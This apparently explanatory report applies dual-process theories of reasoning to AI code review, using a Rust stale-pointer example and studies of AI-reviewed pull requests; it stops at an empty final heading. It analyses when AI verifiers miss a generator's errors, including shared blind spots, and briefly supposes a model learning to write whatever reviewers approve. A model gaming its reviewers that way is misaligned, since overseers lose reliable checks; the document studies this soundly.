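# Dual-process theory and the checking of AI-written code: when a slow verifier catches a fast generator's errors, and when shared biases defeat it

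## How AI-written code is checked, and what undefined behaviour in Rust is

Language models now write a good deal of the world's software, and developers increasingly use models to check it too. One model call writes the code, and another, often to the same model, looks for mistakes. Papers on some of these systems, including the Rust repair tools RustBrain and AkiraRust, describe this division of labour as fast and slow thinking. The terms come from dual-process theories in psychology, which separate Type 1 processing (fast and autonomous) from Type 2 processing (slow and dependent on working memory). Psychologists use these theories to explain when people notice that an intuitive answer is wrong. It is much less clear whether they also predict which errors a model will catch in code.

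Undefined behaviour in the programming language Rust is a useful test case. A program that contains it can look right and print the right output, so a reader or an ordinary test can easily miss it, but a tool can often determine whether it occurred without relying on human judgement.

### Who does the checking

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change as a pull request, which others can review before it merges into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular repositories. About 61% received no review. Of the 12,975 that did, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, agents and humans together 31%, and humans alone 10%. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, rather than judgements of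 the code. On human-written pull requests, that share was under 2%.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests across GitHub and detected an AI review on only 8.8% of them, though this figure misses any reviewer without a recognisable signature. The reviewer was usually the same product that had written the code, with 208,145 pull requests reviewed by the same product and 45,269 by a different one. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a report by He et al. that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. So models do most of the checking that happens, and a great deal of AI-written code gets no recorded review.

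A product that both writes and reviews code may use different models for the two tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) state in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same underlying model for both. Its reviewer runs on every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, runs automatically on every pull request at more than 12,000 organisations, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

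*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, and that people should make only the high-stakes decisions. But Trębacz and colleagues, who built an AI code reviewer, call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### The generate-then-verify loop

In this report, the generator is the model call that writes or repairs the code. The verifier is whatever checks the result, which may be another model call, a test, a compiler or some other tool.

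The generator receives a task and writes a draft. The verifier examines the draft and returns a verdict, usually with feedback such as a comment on a line, a failing test, or an error message. If the verifier rejects the draft, the generator uses the feedback to revise it and sends it back. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a draft or the budget of rounds runs out.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product with about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. The engineers instruct Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents, respond to the comments, and repeat until every agent reviewer approves. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, so the review can end on the models' judgement alone.

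A verifier can approve code that is wrong (a false acceptance) or turn down code that is right (a false rejection). A false rejection wastes a round of work and some of the reader's patience, while a false acceptance ends the loop with the error still in the code.

Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that engineers will bypass a noisy tool. Their rule weighs the expected benefit of a comment against its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if so, *H* the cost of a human checking it, and *F* the damage a false alarm does. The comment is worth making when

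*pS* − *H* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.

With made-up values of *S* = 10, *H* = 1 and *F* = 4, the threshold is *p* > 5/14, or about 36%. A reviewer that gives a real bug a 30% chance of being real should not report it, so a well-tuned reviewer will produce some false acceptances by design.

How much an acceptance is worth also depends on the generator. Suppose a share *w* of drafts is wrong, the verifier accepts wrong drafts at rate *a*, and it rejects correct drafts at rate *r*. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

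*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

With *w* = 0.2, *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, that comes to about 8%. Repeated submissions can make things worse. If the generator keeps submitting wrong drafts and each has an independent 30% chance of being accepted, the chance that one is accepted within five rounds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A false acceptance rate of 30% could mean that the verifier misses three in ten errors of every kind, or that it misses every error of one kind, which makes up 30% of the total, and catches all the others. In the second case, further rounds with the same verifier would not catch the errors it missed. If the generator also tends to make errors of that kind, the pair has a shared blind spot that can't be detected from the average rate.

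### Four ways to arrange the check

The rest of the discussion compares four arrangements, which differ in what the verifier has in common with the generator.

- Same-context review: the generator's model reviews the code in the conversation that produced it, with its earlier reasoning still in view.
- Fresh-context review: the same model reviews the code in a new session, without that reasoning. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that works from the changed lines and the repository's written guidance, which comes close to this arrangement when Codex also wrote the change.
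- Cross-model review: a different model reviews the code.
- Outside check: something other than a model's judgement fixes the verdict. The compiler is one example. Another is Miri, an interpreter that runs Rust programs and reports undefined behaviour on the paths it executes.

Labels in the field data do not correspond exactly to this list. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the most common cross-product pair was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer, with 18,114 cases, but they warn that product boundaries do not necessarily match model boundaries. Deployed systems also combine the arrangements. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 reviewer search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it had only the changed lines. Such a review is still a model's judgement, but it is based partly on evidence from outside the model.

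### Safe Rust, unsafe Rust and undefined behaviour

Rust is a language for software that needs close control over memory, such as operating systems and databases. In *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026) say that Rust's central promise is that valid programs never exhibit undefined behaviour. In ordinary, "safe" Rust, the compiler enforces this by refusing to build code that it cannot show to be safe. Some necessary code is correct but fails that test, so the programmer can put it in a block marked `unsafe`. Inside that block, the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour.

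The keyword unlocks less than its name suggests. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists five operations:

- dereferencing a raw pointer, that is, reading or writing memory through a bare address;
- calling a function that is itself marked unsafe, including any function written in C;
- implementing an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of behaviours that a type promises to provide, and an unsafe one includes promises that the compiler cannot check);
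- reading or changing a mutable static, which is a global variable that any part of the program can alter;
- accessing the fields of a union, a type that stores different kinds of data in the same bytes.

The Rust Project's reference manual, in *Unsafety*, adds the application of certain "unsafe attributes". Rust's other checks still apply. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* stresses that the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that tracks references and rejects conflicting uses of the same data, keeps working inside an unsafe block. Unsafe code is hard to avoid. Tiffany and colleagues cite a study of the 500 most-used Rust libraries in which more than half called into unsafe code, even excluding the standard library.

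Undefined behaviour is an operation for which the language guarantees nothing, and a single instance affects the whole program. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* gives a list that includes data races, values that their type does not allow (such as a true-or-false variable that holds neither), and references to memory that the program has already released. The list may not cover every case, because Rust has no complete formal model of what unsafe code may do.

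Undefined behaviour need not look like a crash. In *Miri*, Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026) give a three-line program that creates an integer from uninitialised memory, asserts that it is less than, equal to or greater than zero, and prints it. When compiled with optimisations by version 1.88 of the Rust compiler, the program fails the assertion. The compiler assumes that undefined behaviour never happens, so when it does happen, the output need not make sense. Moving the print statement up one line makes the error disappear, and the program prints 0.

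### A stale pointer

The later comparisons use an example a little closer to what a programmer might write. A vector, Rust's growable list, keeps its elements side by side in one block of memory with a fixed capacity.

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut v = vec![10, 20, 30, 40]; // four elements, room for four
    let p = v.as_ptr();               // raw pointer to the first element
    v.push(50);                       // no room left: the vector moves
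    let first = unsafe { *p };        // read through the old pointer
    println!("{first}");
}
```

Pushing a fifth element onto the full vector requires a larger block of memory. The vector typically copies its elements to the new block and releases the old one, but `p` still holds the old address. `p` is now a dangling pointer because the bytes it points to no longer belong to a live allocation, and reading through it is undefined behaviour.

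The compiler would reject this mistake if the program used a reference instead of a raw pointer. Google's *Borrow Errors*, part of a Rust course, shows the compiler rejecting almost the same program, with `let elem = &vec[2]` before the push and a use of `elem` after it. The Rust Project's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* explains that a push to the end of a vector can invalidate a reference to the front because it may move all the elements, leaving the reference pointing to deallocated memory. The raw-pointer version compiles because a raw pointer has no record of what it borrowed, so the borrow checker stops tracking the vector as soon as `as_ptr` returns. Creating a raw pointer is a safe operation, and the only suspicious step is inside `unsafe`, where the compiler relies on the programmer to ensure that the pointer is valid.

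The program may well print 10, the right answer. The memory allocator sometimes enlarges the old block in place, using free space directly after it, so the old address still works. If the vector does move, the old bytes may survive until something overwrites them. The read is illegal in both cases, because the standard library's rules for allocators forbid access through the old pointer even when the block has stayed in place. A different optimisation setting or an unrelated edit could also change the result.

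A passing test therefore says little about this program, and it says less still about the same code inside a library:

```rust
pub fn push_and_first(v: &mut Vec<i32>, x: i32) -> i32 {
    let p = v.as_ptr();
    v.push(x);
    unsafe { *p }
}
```

Suppose a test calls this function with a vector that has three elements and room for ten. The push fits without moving the elements, so the run contains no undefined behaviour and Miri would report nothing. The function is still wrong, because its signature lets safe code pass a full vector.

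Rust programmers call such a function unsound. An interface is sound if no safe code calling it can cause undefined behaviour through it. This must hold for every possible caller, but a test checks only one call. According to the Rust Project's *Miri* documentation, a report of undefined behaviour shows that the code is unsound, while a clean run may only mean that the tester has more inputs to try. An easy repair is to read `v[0]` after the push, with no pointer or unsafe block.

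Similar errors are common in published code. Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the test suites of 59,136 Rust libraries, and the tests triggered undefined behaviour in 4,595 of them, or 7.8%. The share of unsound libraries is probably higher, because the tests covered only some of the ways to call each library.

### Four views of when a checker succeeds

Each line of `push_and_first` is ordinary. To see the fault, a reviewer has to connect the push on one line with the pointer from the line before, and know that a push can move a vector's elements in memory. Four views differ on when a verifier will catch this.

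On the default-interventionist view, the fast first answer ("this looks fine") stands unless something prompts slow thinking to change it. On the conflict-detection view, doubt starts earlier, when a second fast response, such as a learned unease about pointers held across a push, competes with the first. On the shared-failure view, the value of a check depends mainly on whether the writer and checker go wrong on the same cases, however long the checker thinks. On the outside-evidence view, it depends on the evidence the check adds from outside the model, such as the result of running the function on a full vector.

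## The default-interventionist view: slow thinking corrects a fast answer when something prompts it

A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind at once is 10 cents. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain that this is wrong because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 110 cents and the pair 120. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat 105.

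In default-interventionist theories, Type 1 processing supplies 10 cents as the default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. Checking it takes one addition, which nearly any adult can do. So these theories have to explain why people often don't check the answer, and what prompts them to check when they do.

### Three models of how fast and slow thinking interact

In *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning*, Evans (2007) distinguished three ways the two kinds of thinking might interact. In *Processing Time Evidence for a Default-Interventionist Model of Probability Judgments*, Gillard, Van Dooren and colleagues (2009) explained how the three differ.

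- In a pre-emptive model, some surface feature of the problem settles at the outset whether the person will think fast or slow. Only one kind of thinking runs, so the two never conflict.
- In a parallel-competitive model, both kinds start at once. If they reach the same answer, the person gives it. If they disagree, the person has to resolve the conflict.
- In a default-interventionist model, fast thinking goes first and supplies an answer. Slow thinking may then examine that answer and change it, but it often accepts anything plausible.

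Gillard and colleagues tested the last two models against each other. They showed 88 students pairs of boxes containing black and white marbles and asked which box gave the better chance of drawing a black one. The tempting shortcut, picking the box with more black marbles, gives the wrong answer when that box also holds many more white ones. The shortcut failed on 20% of the trials for one group of students and on 80% for the other.

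When the shortcut rarely failed, students got 64% of the misleading pairs right. When it usually failed, they got 80% right, though statistical support for the difference was marginal (*p* = .07). The response times are stronger evidence, because students in the second group also took longer over the pairs on which the shortcut worked. A parallel-competitive model does not explain this, since those pairs contain no conflict to resolve. The delay makes sense if slow thinking is an optional second step and these students had come to distrust the shortcut enough to check it even when it was right. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so they could only have learned to distrust it from their own checks. Gillard and colleagues infer that people monitor their intuitions less closely when the default is usually right.

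Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, also prefer the default-interventionist model, for two reasons. Type 1 processing is much faster, so in a parallel model the fast answer would have to wait for the slow one before any conflict between them could be resolved. Type 2 processing also uses working memory, which is too limited to use on every problem. They expect Type 2 processing to intervene only when "difficulty, novelty, and motivation combine" to require it.

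Evans and Stanovich also narrow the definitions. They define Type 1 processing by its autonomy, and Type 2 processing by its use of working memory to keep a supposition apart from what the person believes, as in "suppose the ball costs 10 cents; then the bat costs 110". Type 1 processing is usually faster, but neither speed nor accuracy defines the distinction. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame every error on fast thinking and credit every correct answer to slow thinking.

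Kahneman and Frederick, whose 2002 theory has the same default-interventionist structure, described one way a default goes wrong. In attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. A reviewer of `push_and_first` should ask whether it is safe for every possible caller, but may instead answer the much easier question of whether the function looks like ordinary Rust, which it does.

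### What prompts a second look

The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that when slow thinking starts depends on how the first answer feels. *INSTINCT VS REASON*, the abstract of a talk on this idea, separates an intuition into the content of the answer and a judgement of how right that answer feels. Thompson calls this judgement the "feeling of rightness".

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook tested the proposal in 2011 by asking people to answer each problem twice. Participants first gave the answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. They then had as long as they liked to reconsider and give a final answer. The researchers measured slow thinking by how long people spent reconsidering and whether they changed their answer. Evans and Stanovich report that people who were confident in their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. This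 pattern also appears on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so feeling confident can keep people from checking answers they ought to check.

The feeling that an answer is right seems to come partly from speed. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) found that, on two kinds of reasoning problem, the faster people produced their first answer, the more right it felt.

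A puzzle called the Wason selection task shows the consequences. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. According to Evans and Stanovich, about 10% of people choose those two. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. In an experiment with 104 people, choices that matched the rule's wording were faster, felt more right and prompted less rethinking than other choices.

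The 2011 experiments measured the feeling of rightness without manipulating it, so they can't show that the feeling controls the rethinking. Something else, such as the problem's difficulty, might influence both. But if the account is roughly correct, `push_and_first` is a bad case for any reviewer who depends on such a signal, because its three short lines contain nothing to slow the reader down.

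Generated code could make this worse. Evans and Stanovich call an environment "hostile" to fast thinking if it lacks familiar cues to rely on, or if someone has arranged the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers do. A language model that has learned to write whatever reviewers approve could create the second kind of environment without anyone intending it.

### Three conditions for a correction

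Thinking again does not guarantee a better answer. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich says that correcting an answer requires detection, override and "mindware", his word for the learned rules and knowledge a problem calls for. To correct the 10-cent answer, someone has to notice that the prices don't add up, give up that answer, and know the arithmetic.

Stanovich (2018) arranged these requirements along a continuum, which Burič reproduces in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (2023). At one end, the person lacks the rule and cannot detect the error, because nothing they know clashes with the default. In the middle, they have learned the rule but do not apply it automatically. They may miss the clash, notice it but keep the default, or correct the answer. At the other end, the rule is automatic, and the right answer may come first.

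This gives a simple formula. Let *K* mean that the checker knows the relevant rule, *D* that it detects the clash, and *O* that it overrides the default. The chance of correcting a wrong first answer is then

P(correction) = P(*K*) × P(*D* | *K*) × P(*O* | *K*, *D*).

The multiplication is ordinary probability theory. Stanovich adds the claim that a correction needs all three, which leaves out corrections that come from lucky guesses or from objections made for the wrong reason.

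In a hypothetical example, a verifier checks 100 unsound functions. It has the relevant rule for 90 of them, detects the clash in half of those, and rejects the code in 80% of the cases it detects. It therefore catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the functions, or 36, and wrongly accepts 64. Of those 64, it lacked the rule for 10, missed the clash in 45, and detected the clash but accepted the code anyway in 9.

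Now suppose the developers run the same review five times and reject the code if any run objects. If the runs are independent for errors whose rule the verifier knows, such an error gets past all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The five runs catch errors in about 83 functions. More runs can't raise that above 90, the number of functions for which the verifier knows the rule. If it knew the rule for only 30, five runs would catch about 28, and the maximum would be 30. Extra thinking makes detection and override more likely, but it raises the maximum only if it lets the model work out the missing rule or look it up.

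In code review, override can involve two parties, with the verifier rejecting the draft and the generator writing the replacement, so a correct rejection may still lead to a bad repair. A failure to override can also be deliberate, as when Trębacz and colleagues tuned their reviewer to withhold doubtful comments.

Burič tested part of Stanovich's model on 196 people. To measure how automatic their knowledge was, Burič gave them neutral problems, which have no tempting wrong answer, and had them respond within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. People who did well on these also did somewhat better on misleading problems of the same type, with correlations of .19 for syllogisms and .29 for problems about proportions in a group. However, people with more automatic knowledge were not better at detecting conflicts on all but one measure. Burič concludes that the results give the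 model little support.

That counts against the idea that learning a rule better makes errors easier to detect. It leaves open whether someone who doesn't know the rule at all can detect the error, and the ceiling in the example depends on whether they can.

A developer can give the verifier the equivalent of a neutral problem by asking it directly whether a push can invalidate a pointer taken earlier. If it answers correctly but still approves `push_and_first`, the failure was in detection or override, since the verifier had the relevant knowledge.

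### When slow thinking defends the first answer

Slow thinking sometimes justifies the default answer instead of testing it. Evans and Stanovich point out that people who give the matching answer on the selection task defend it by appealing to the logic of the task, rather than saying that they picked the cards the rule mentioned. The earliest dual-process account gave slow thinking this role, and later accounts put more weight on its ability to reach new conclusions. Evans has since revised the default-interventionist model to include both roles, so that slow thinking normally supports the default but sometimes intervenes.

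A long review is therefore weak evidence of a careful one. A verifier might explain that `p` is valid because a vector cannot be empty just after a push. The vector is not empty, but `p` may still hold the address of the old block.

There is also evidence against a simple sequence of a fast wrong answer followed by a slow right one. For *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues asked 112 students to judge 64 arguments, half of them by logic and half by whether the conclusion was believable. One argument had the premises "all cannons are pooblings" and "no pooblings are weapons" and the conclusion "some cannons are weapons", which is believable but does not follow.

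If belief always supplies the default, everyone should find it easy to judge by belief, without interference from logic. The students with the lowest scores on tests of ability and analytic thinking fitted this prediction, doing better when they judged by belief on problems where belief and logic conflicted. Higher-scoring students did better on these problems when they judged by logic. A second experiment, with 224 students, used problems where stereotypes conflicted with statistics. It showed the same reversal, even among students who had to answer within about five seconds. This suggests that for some people the logical answer is the fast one.

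These problems were fairly easy, and Thompson and colleagues expect slow thinking to matter more on harder ones. They cite *When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016), which varied the difficulty. On the hardest problems, belief interfered more with logic than logic did with belief, as the older theory predicts. The 2018 paper, which Evans co-wrote, shows that the default differs from person to person, but its results don't refute the view that a default stands until something overturns it.

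This creates a problem for a model that checks its own code. If the generator applies the rule about moving vectors automatically, it is unlikely to write `push_and_first`. The faulty drafts that reach the verifier will therefore come disproportionately from cases where the generator had learned the rule weakly or not at all. If the same model is the verifier, its knowledge in those cases may be much worse than its general knowledge of Rust suggests.

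### Applying the theory to a loop that always checks

On Evans and Stanovich's definition, a verifier does something like Type 2 processing when it reasons about a supposed case, such as a caller that passes a full vector. If it approves the code without such reasoning, it has only produced another default response, even though it ran second. Order and speed don't define the two types, so the fast-and-slow description of Rust repair systems is not enough to label the generator's call Type 1 and the verifier's call Type 2.

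An automatic review loop also seems to leave nothing for the theory to explain. Psychologists need to explain when people check their intuitions because people do so only some of the time. Codex's reviewer runs on every pull request inside OpenAI, whether or not the draft looks suspicious, because the developers decided when review would happen before any code was written.

A defender of the theory can reply that a mandatory call to the verifier guarantees a check but not a thorough one. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of processing from modes, and say that Type 2 processing can be slow and careful or quick and casual. A verifier that has to return a verdict can still accept the first plausible reading, or use its whole budget to justify the draft. Similarly, if a teacher made everyone tick a box saying "I have checked my answer" on the bat-and-ball problem, some would presumably still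 give the wrong answer of 10 cents.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the theory has to explain. The feeling of rightness was meant to predict whether people think again and for how long. The theory would now have to predict how thoroughly a language model examines a draft, and the human experiments don't show what would predict that. Some of their findings may not transfer to models. The students Gillard and colleagues tested adjusted their checking over 120 trials, but a verifier in a new session has no memory of earlier drafts, so any laxity would have to come from its training or its input.

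The theory also risks becoming circular. If every missed bug counts as evidence of shallow thinking, no result could count against it. It needs a measure of depth that does not depend on whether the verifier found the bug. One candidate is whether the review describes a specific case in which the code might fail. If the reply is right, requiring the verifier to describe the caller most likely to break the function should help more than asking for a second general review of the same length.

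Another criticism is that the theory does not really involve two processes. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their default-interventionist model closely resembles the "unimodel", a rival single-process theory. A single process that tried easy rules first, and harder ones if time and motivation allowed, would also produce 10 cents by default and 5 cents after some effort.

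Evans and Stanovich had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. They argue that if time pressure and memory load only made a single process harder to run, people would guess more at random. Instead, people become less accurate and more biased towards believable conclusions. Brain-imaging studies also find different regions active for the two kinds of answer. A defender of the unimodel could reply that people under pressure fall back on rules that take less effort. Evans and Stanovich anticipate this reply but find it implausible given the range of evidence.

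Their evidence is about people, but the criticism applies more strongly to AI-written code. When one language model both writes and reviews, the same network produces both outputs, and the two calls may differ only in their instructions, context and budget. No separate working-memory system starts up for the second call. The three conditions still apply, because a single process can also lack a rule, miss a clash or fail to act on it. But calling the second call "slow thinking" is no reason to expect it to correct the first.

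### Predictions for the stale pointer

Suppose a model has written `push_and_first` and can explain, when asked, that a push may move a vector's elements. The model has the relevant knowledge, so on the default-interventionist view any failure is one of detection or override. The four checking arrangements should differ in how much they help with detection and override.

Same-context review should do worst. The conversation already contains the default answer and perhaps some reasons for it, such as a remark that a raw pointer avoids a borrow checker error. The model can easily extend that reasoning instead of questioning it, so this arrangement should also produce the most reviews that defend the code at length.

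A new session removes those reasons, so fresh-context review should catch more errors. The gain should be modest, because the same three lines are likely to look just as ordinary to the same model. There should be no gain for rules the model doesn't know. If it never learned that the old pointer is invalid even when the block stays in place, a new session won't teach it that.

On the default-interventionist view, cross-model review should catch more errors than fresh-context review if the second model has learned a rule that the first lacks, or if it initially judges the code less favourably. Otherwise, the two should catch about the same number of errors. The shared-failure view predicts a difference between the two whenever the second model fails on different cases, even if it has learned no more rules and judges code no less favourably overall.

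An outside check can prompt intervention even when the draft seems right. If a test passes a full vector and Miri reports undefined behaviour, the model will almost certainly detect the error. But it might still make the wrong repair, such as increasing the capacity of the test's vector, which would make the report disappear but leave the function unsound.

If the test's vector starts with spare capacity, Miri reports no error. The view predicts that this clean result will make the draft seem more right and so reduce further checking. A model reviewer given the result should therefore miss the stale pointer more often than one that isn't.

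## The conflict-detection view: doubt begins when two fast answers compete

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys (2023) points out that a common explanation of what makes people start checking the answer "10 cents" is circular. According to this explanation, slow thinking monitors intuitions and intervenes when one clashes with logic or arithmetic. But if only slow thinking can produce the answer "5 cents", it must already be running before "10 cents" has anything to clash with, so the clash can't be what starts it.

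De Neys considers several solutions to this problem. A light form of slow thinking could do the monitoring. But if light effort is enough to find the correct answer, that answer never needed hard thinking, and if it isn't enough, the monitor has nothing to compare the intuition with. A third system that compares the other two has the same problem. If both kinds of thinking ran all the time, no switch would be needed, but people would be thinking hard about everything. The view that people switch to slow thinking only when someone tells them to is at least consistent, but some people plainly do correct themselves without prompting.

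His own solution is that fast thinking can supply both answers. Most adults have done enough arithmetic that they quickly get some sense of the right answer as well as the tempting one when they see the numbers in the problem, and the conflict between the two starts slow thinking. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen many stale-pointer bugs might feel uneasy about `push_and_first` before working out what is wrong with it.

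### Measuring doubt with paired problems

Experimenters look for this kind of unease by writing two versions of the same problem. In De Neys's example, drawing a red marble wins a prize, and people choose between a small tray of 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray of 100. In the conflict version, the large tray has nine red marbles. The small tray gives better odds (10% against 9%), but nine red marbles look more promising than one. In the other version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so the count and the proportion both favour it and there is no conflict.

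Someone who picks the large tray both times may have ignored the proportions. But if they registered the proportions at all, they should hesitate more over the first version, so experimenters compare response times and confidence across the two versions. De Neys reports that people who answer conflict problems wrongly generally take longer and feel less sure than they do on no-conflict problems. The difference also appears when time pressure or a memory task limits slow thinking.

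Recall is a less direct measure. Suppose a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a randomly chosen member is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the group sizes make an engineer more likely. After a series of such problems, experimenters give participants a surprise memory test on the group sizes. People remember the sizes better for conflict problems than for no-conflict ones, even if they had to keep something else in memory while reasoning. In one experiment, this extra load caused more reasoning errors but did not affect recall for the conflict problems. This suggests that noticing the clash takes little working memory, though it doesn't show that people knew why the numbers mattered.

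### Right answers at the first attempt

Thompson's method of asking for two answers, one immediate and one after reflection, is a more direct test. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used it in four experiments with 419 people and tried to make sure that the first answer was intuitive. In the first experiment, they only told people to answer at once. In the second, they set a deadline of three seconds, about the time a separate group had needed just to read a problem and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots.

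The participants judged syllogisms and solved problems like the one about boxers and engineers. On the conflict problems, their answers fell into four patterns.

| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People who finished with the right answer had usually given it at the start, 74.8% of the time on the group-size problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms. If correct answers came from slow thinking overriding a fast mistake, most of them would be in the "wrong, then right" row. After reflection, people corrected only about 15% of their wrong first answers on the group-size problems and 11% on the syllogisms.

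Each problem offered only two options, so some of the early successes could be lucky guesses. But people's first answers were much more accurate on no-conflict problems, which would not happen if they were clicking at random. Because of the two-option format, the experiments also show only that people can quickly pick the right answer. Bago and De Neys compare this to recognising a name on a list without being able to recall it, and doubt that people could justify their fast answers without slow thinking. A reviewer might likewise have a sound hunch about `push_and_first` without being able to name a caller that breaks it.

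The confidence ratings matter more for error detection because they show that doubt, though common, is faint for the errors people go on to keep. People who gave a wrong answer to a group-size problem and kept it were at first only about 6 points less confident, on a scale of 100, than on no-conflict problems. On syllogisms the drop was not statistically significant. People had much more doubt about first answers they later changed. When they abandoned a correct answer, for instance, their initial confidence had been more than 20 points below the no-conflict level on both tasks.

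### How strong the competing answer has to be

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, divide reasoning into three stages. A problem first prompts one or more fast responses. If these disagree, the person may or may not detect the conflict. Detection then leads to slow thinking, in which the person can reject the first response or find reasons to keep it. An error can therefore survive because the person missed the conflict, or noticed it and rationalised the answer. These correspond to failures of detection and override in Stanovich's account.

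De Neys adds a rule for when the slow thinking starts and stops. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how much practice has tied that response to the features of the problem. If the two strengths are *I*₁ and *I*₂, one possible measure of uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

Slow thinking starts when *U* rises above a threshold. It then changes the strengths of the two intuitions, for example by suppressing one or finding an argument for the other, and stops when *U* falls below the threshold again.

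Suppose the threshold for *U* is 0.6 and a reviewer's sense that `push_and_first` looks like ordinary Rust has a strength of 0.9. If unease about holding a pointer across a push has a strength of 0.2, *U* is 0.3 and the reviewer approves the function without further thought. If the unease has a strength of 0.7, *U* is 0.8 and the reviewer thinks again. Thinking again may expose the bug or produce an argument that the pointer is fine, and either result lowers *U*.

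These invented numbers show how this view differs from the simpler default-interventionist one. A reviewer who knows the rule will doubt the code only if it brings the rule to mind quickly, and almost as strongly as the impression that nothing is wrong.

The formula gives a *U* of 1 when two intuitions are equally strong, and also when there is no intuition at all. De Neys intends this, since an unfamiliar problem should also prompt slow thinking, but it means that high uncertainty could come from either conflict or ignorance.

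### Where detection fails, and what the experiments can show

Some reasoners show no sign of detecting a conflict. De Neys cites studies that did not find detection, and other researchers found that a sizeable share of people who give the wrong answer to marble problems show no extra hesitation. On group-size problems, detection seems to depend largely on extreme numbers, such as 995 against 5.

The type of inference matters too. In experiments that varied the logic, people who wrongly rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions were slower than on matching no-conflict problems, even when the argument took a harder form. People who wrongly accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions showed no such slowing. One invalid argument was "All dogs have legs, Labradors have legs, therefore Labradors are dogs." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Approving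 `push_and_first` because it prints the right number is a similar mistake, so the lack of slowing is a bad sign for code review.

Burič's results also fit poorly with the idea that practice strengthens the competing intuition, because people with more automatic knowledge were mostly no better at detecting conflicts.

Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, object that De Neys's framework needlessly restricts theories of reasoning, and that his adjustments to it raise questions of parsimony and falsifiability. Nobody observes the strengths of the two fast answers directly, so a supporter of the model can infer that they were close whenever a person stops to think and far apart whenever the person doesn't.

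De Neys acknowledges that dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds or how much memory load separates intuition from deliberation, so a critic can always attribute a fast correct answer to a little hidden deliberation. He replies that stricter deadlines and heavier loads typically leave the results unchanged, which would be surprising if hidden deliberation were producing the correct answers. Bago and De Neys's confidence ratings also help. People gave the first rating before they could change their answer, so low confidence can predict a change rather than only explain it afterwards.

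Feiman raises a different objection in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*. He compares studying reasoning with conflict problems to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two rows with the same number of coins, then spread one row out. Children as old as six said the numbers now differed, and Piaget concluded that they could not yet reason about number separately from length. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood far more than he had thought.

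De Neys limits his claims to situations in which an intuition conflicts with a logical or mathematical rule. Feiman accepts this as a description of such theories but thinks a theory of reasoning should also explain how people reason when nothing interferes. In code review, the interference is what needs explaining, since the verifier always has a finished and plausible draft in front of it. But Feiman's warning applies to the interpretation of a missed bug. A missed bug reveals little about whether the verifier knows the rule, so developers have to test that separately with a direct question.

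### What could count as conflict inside a language model

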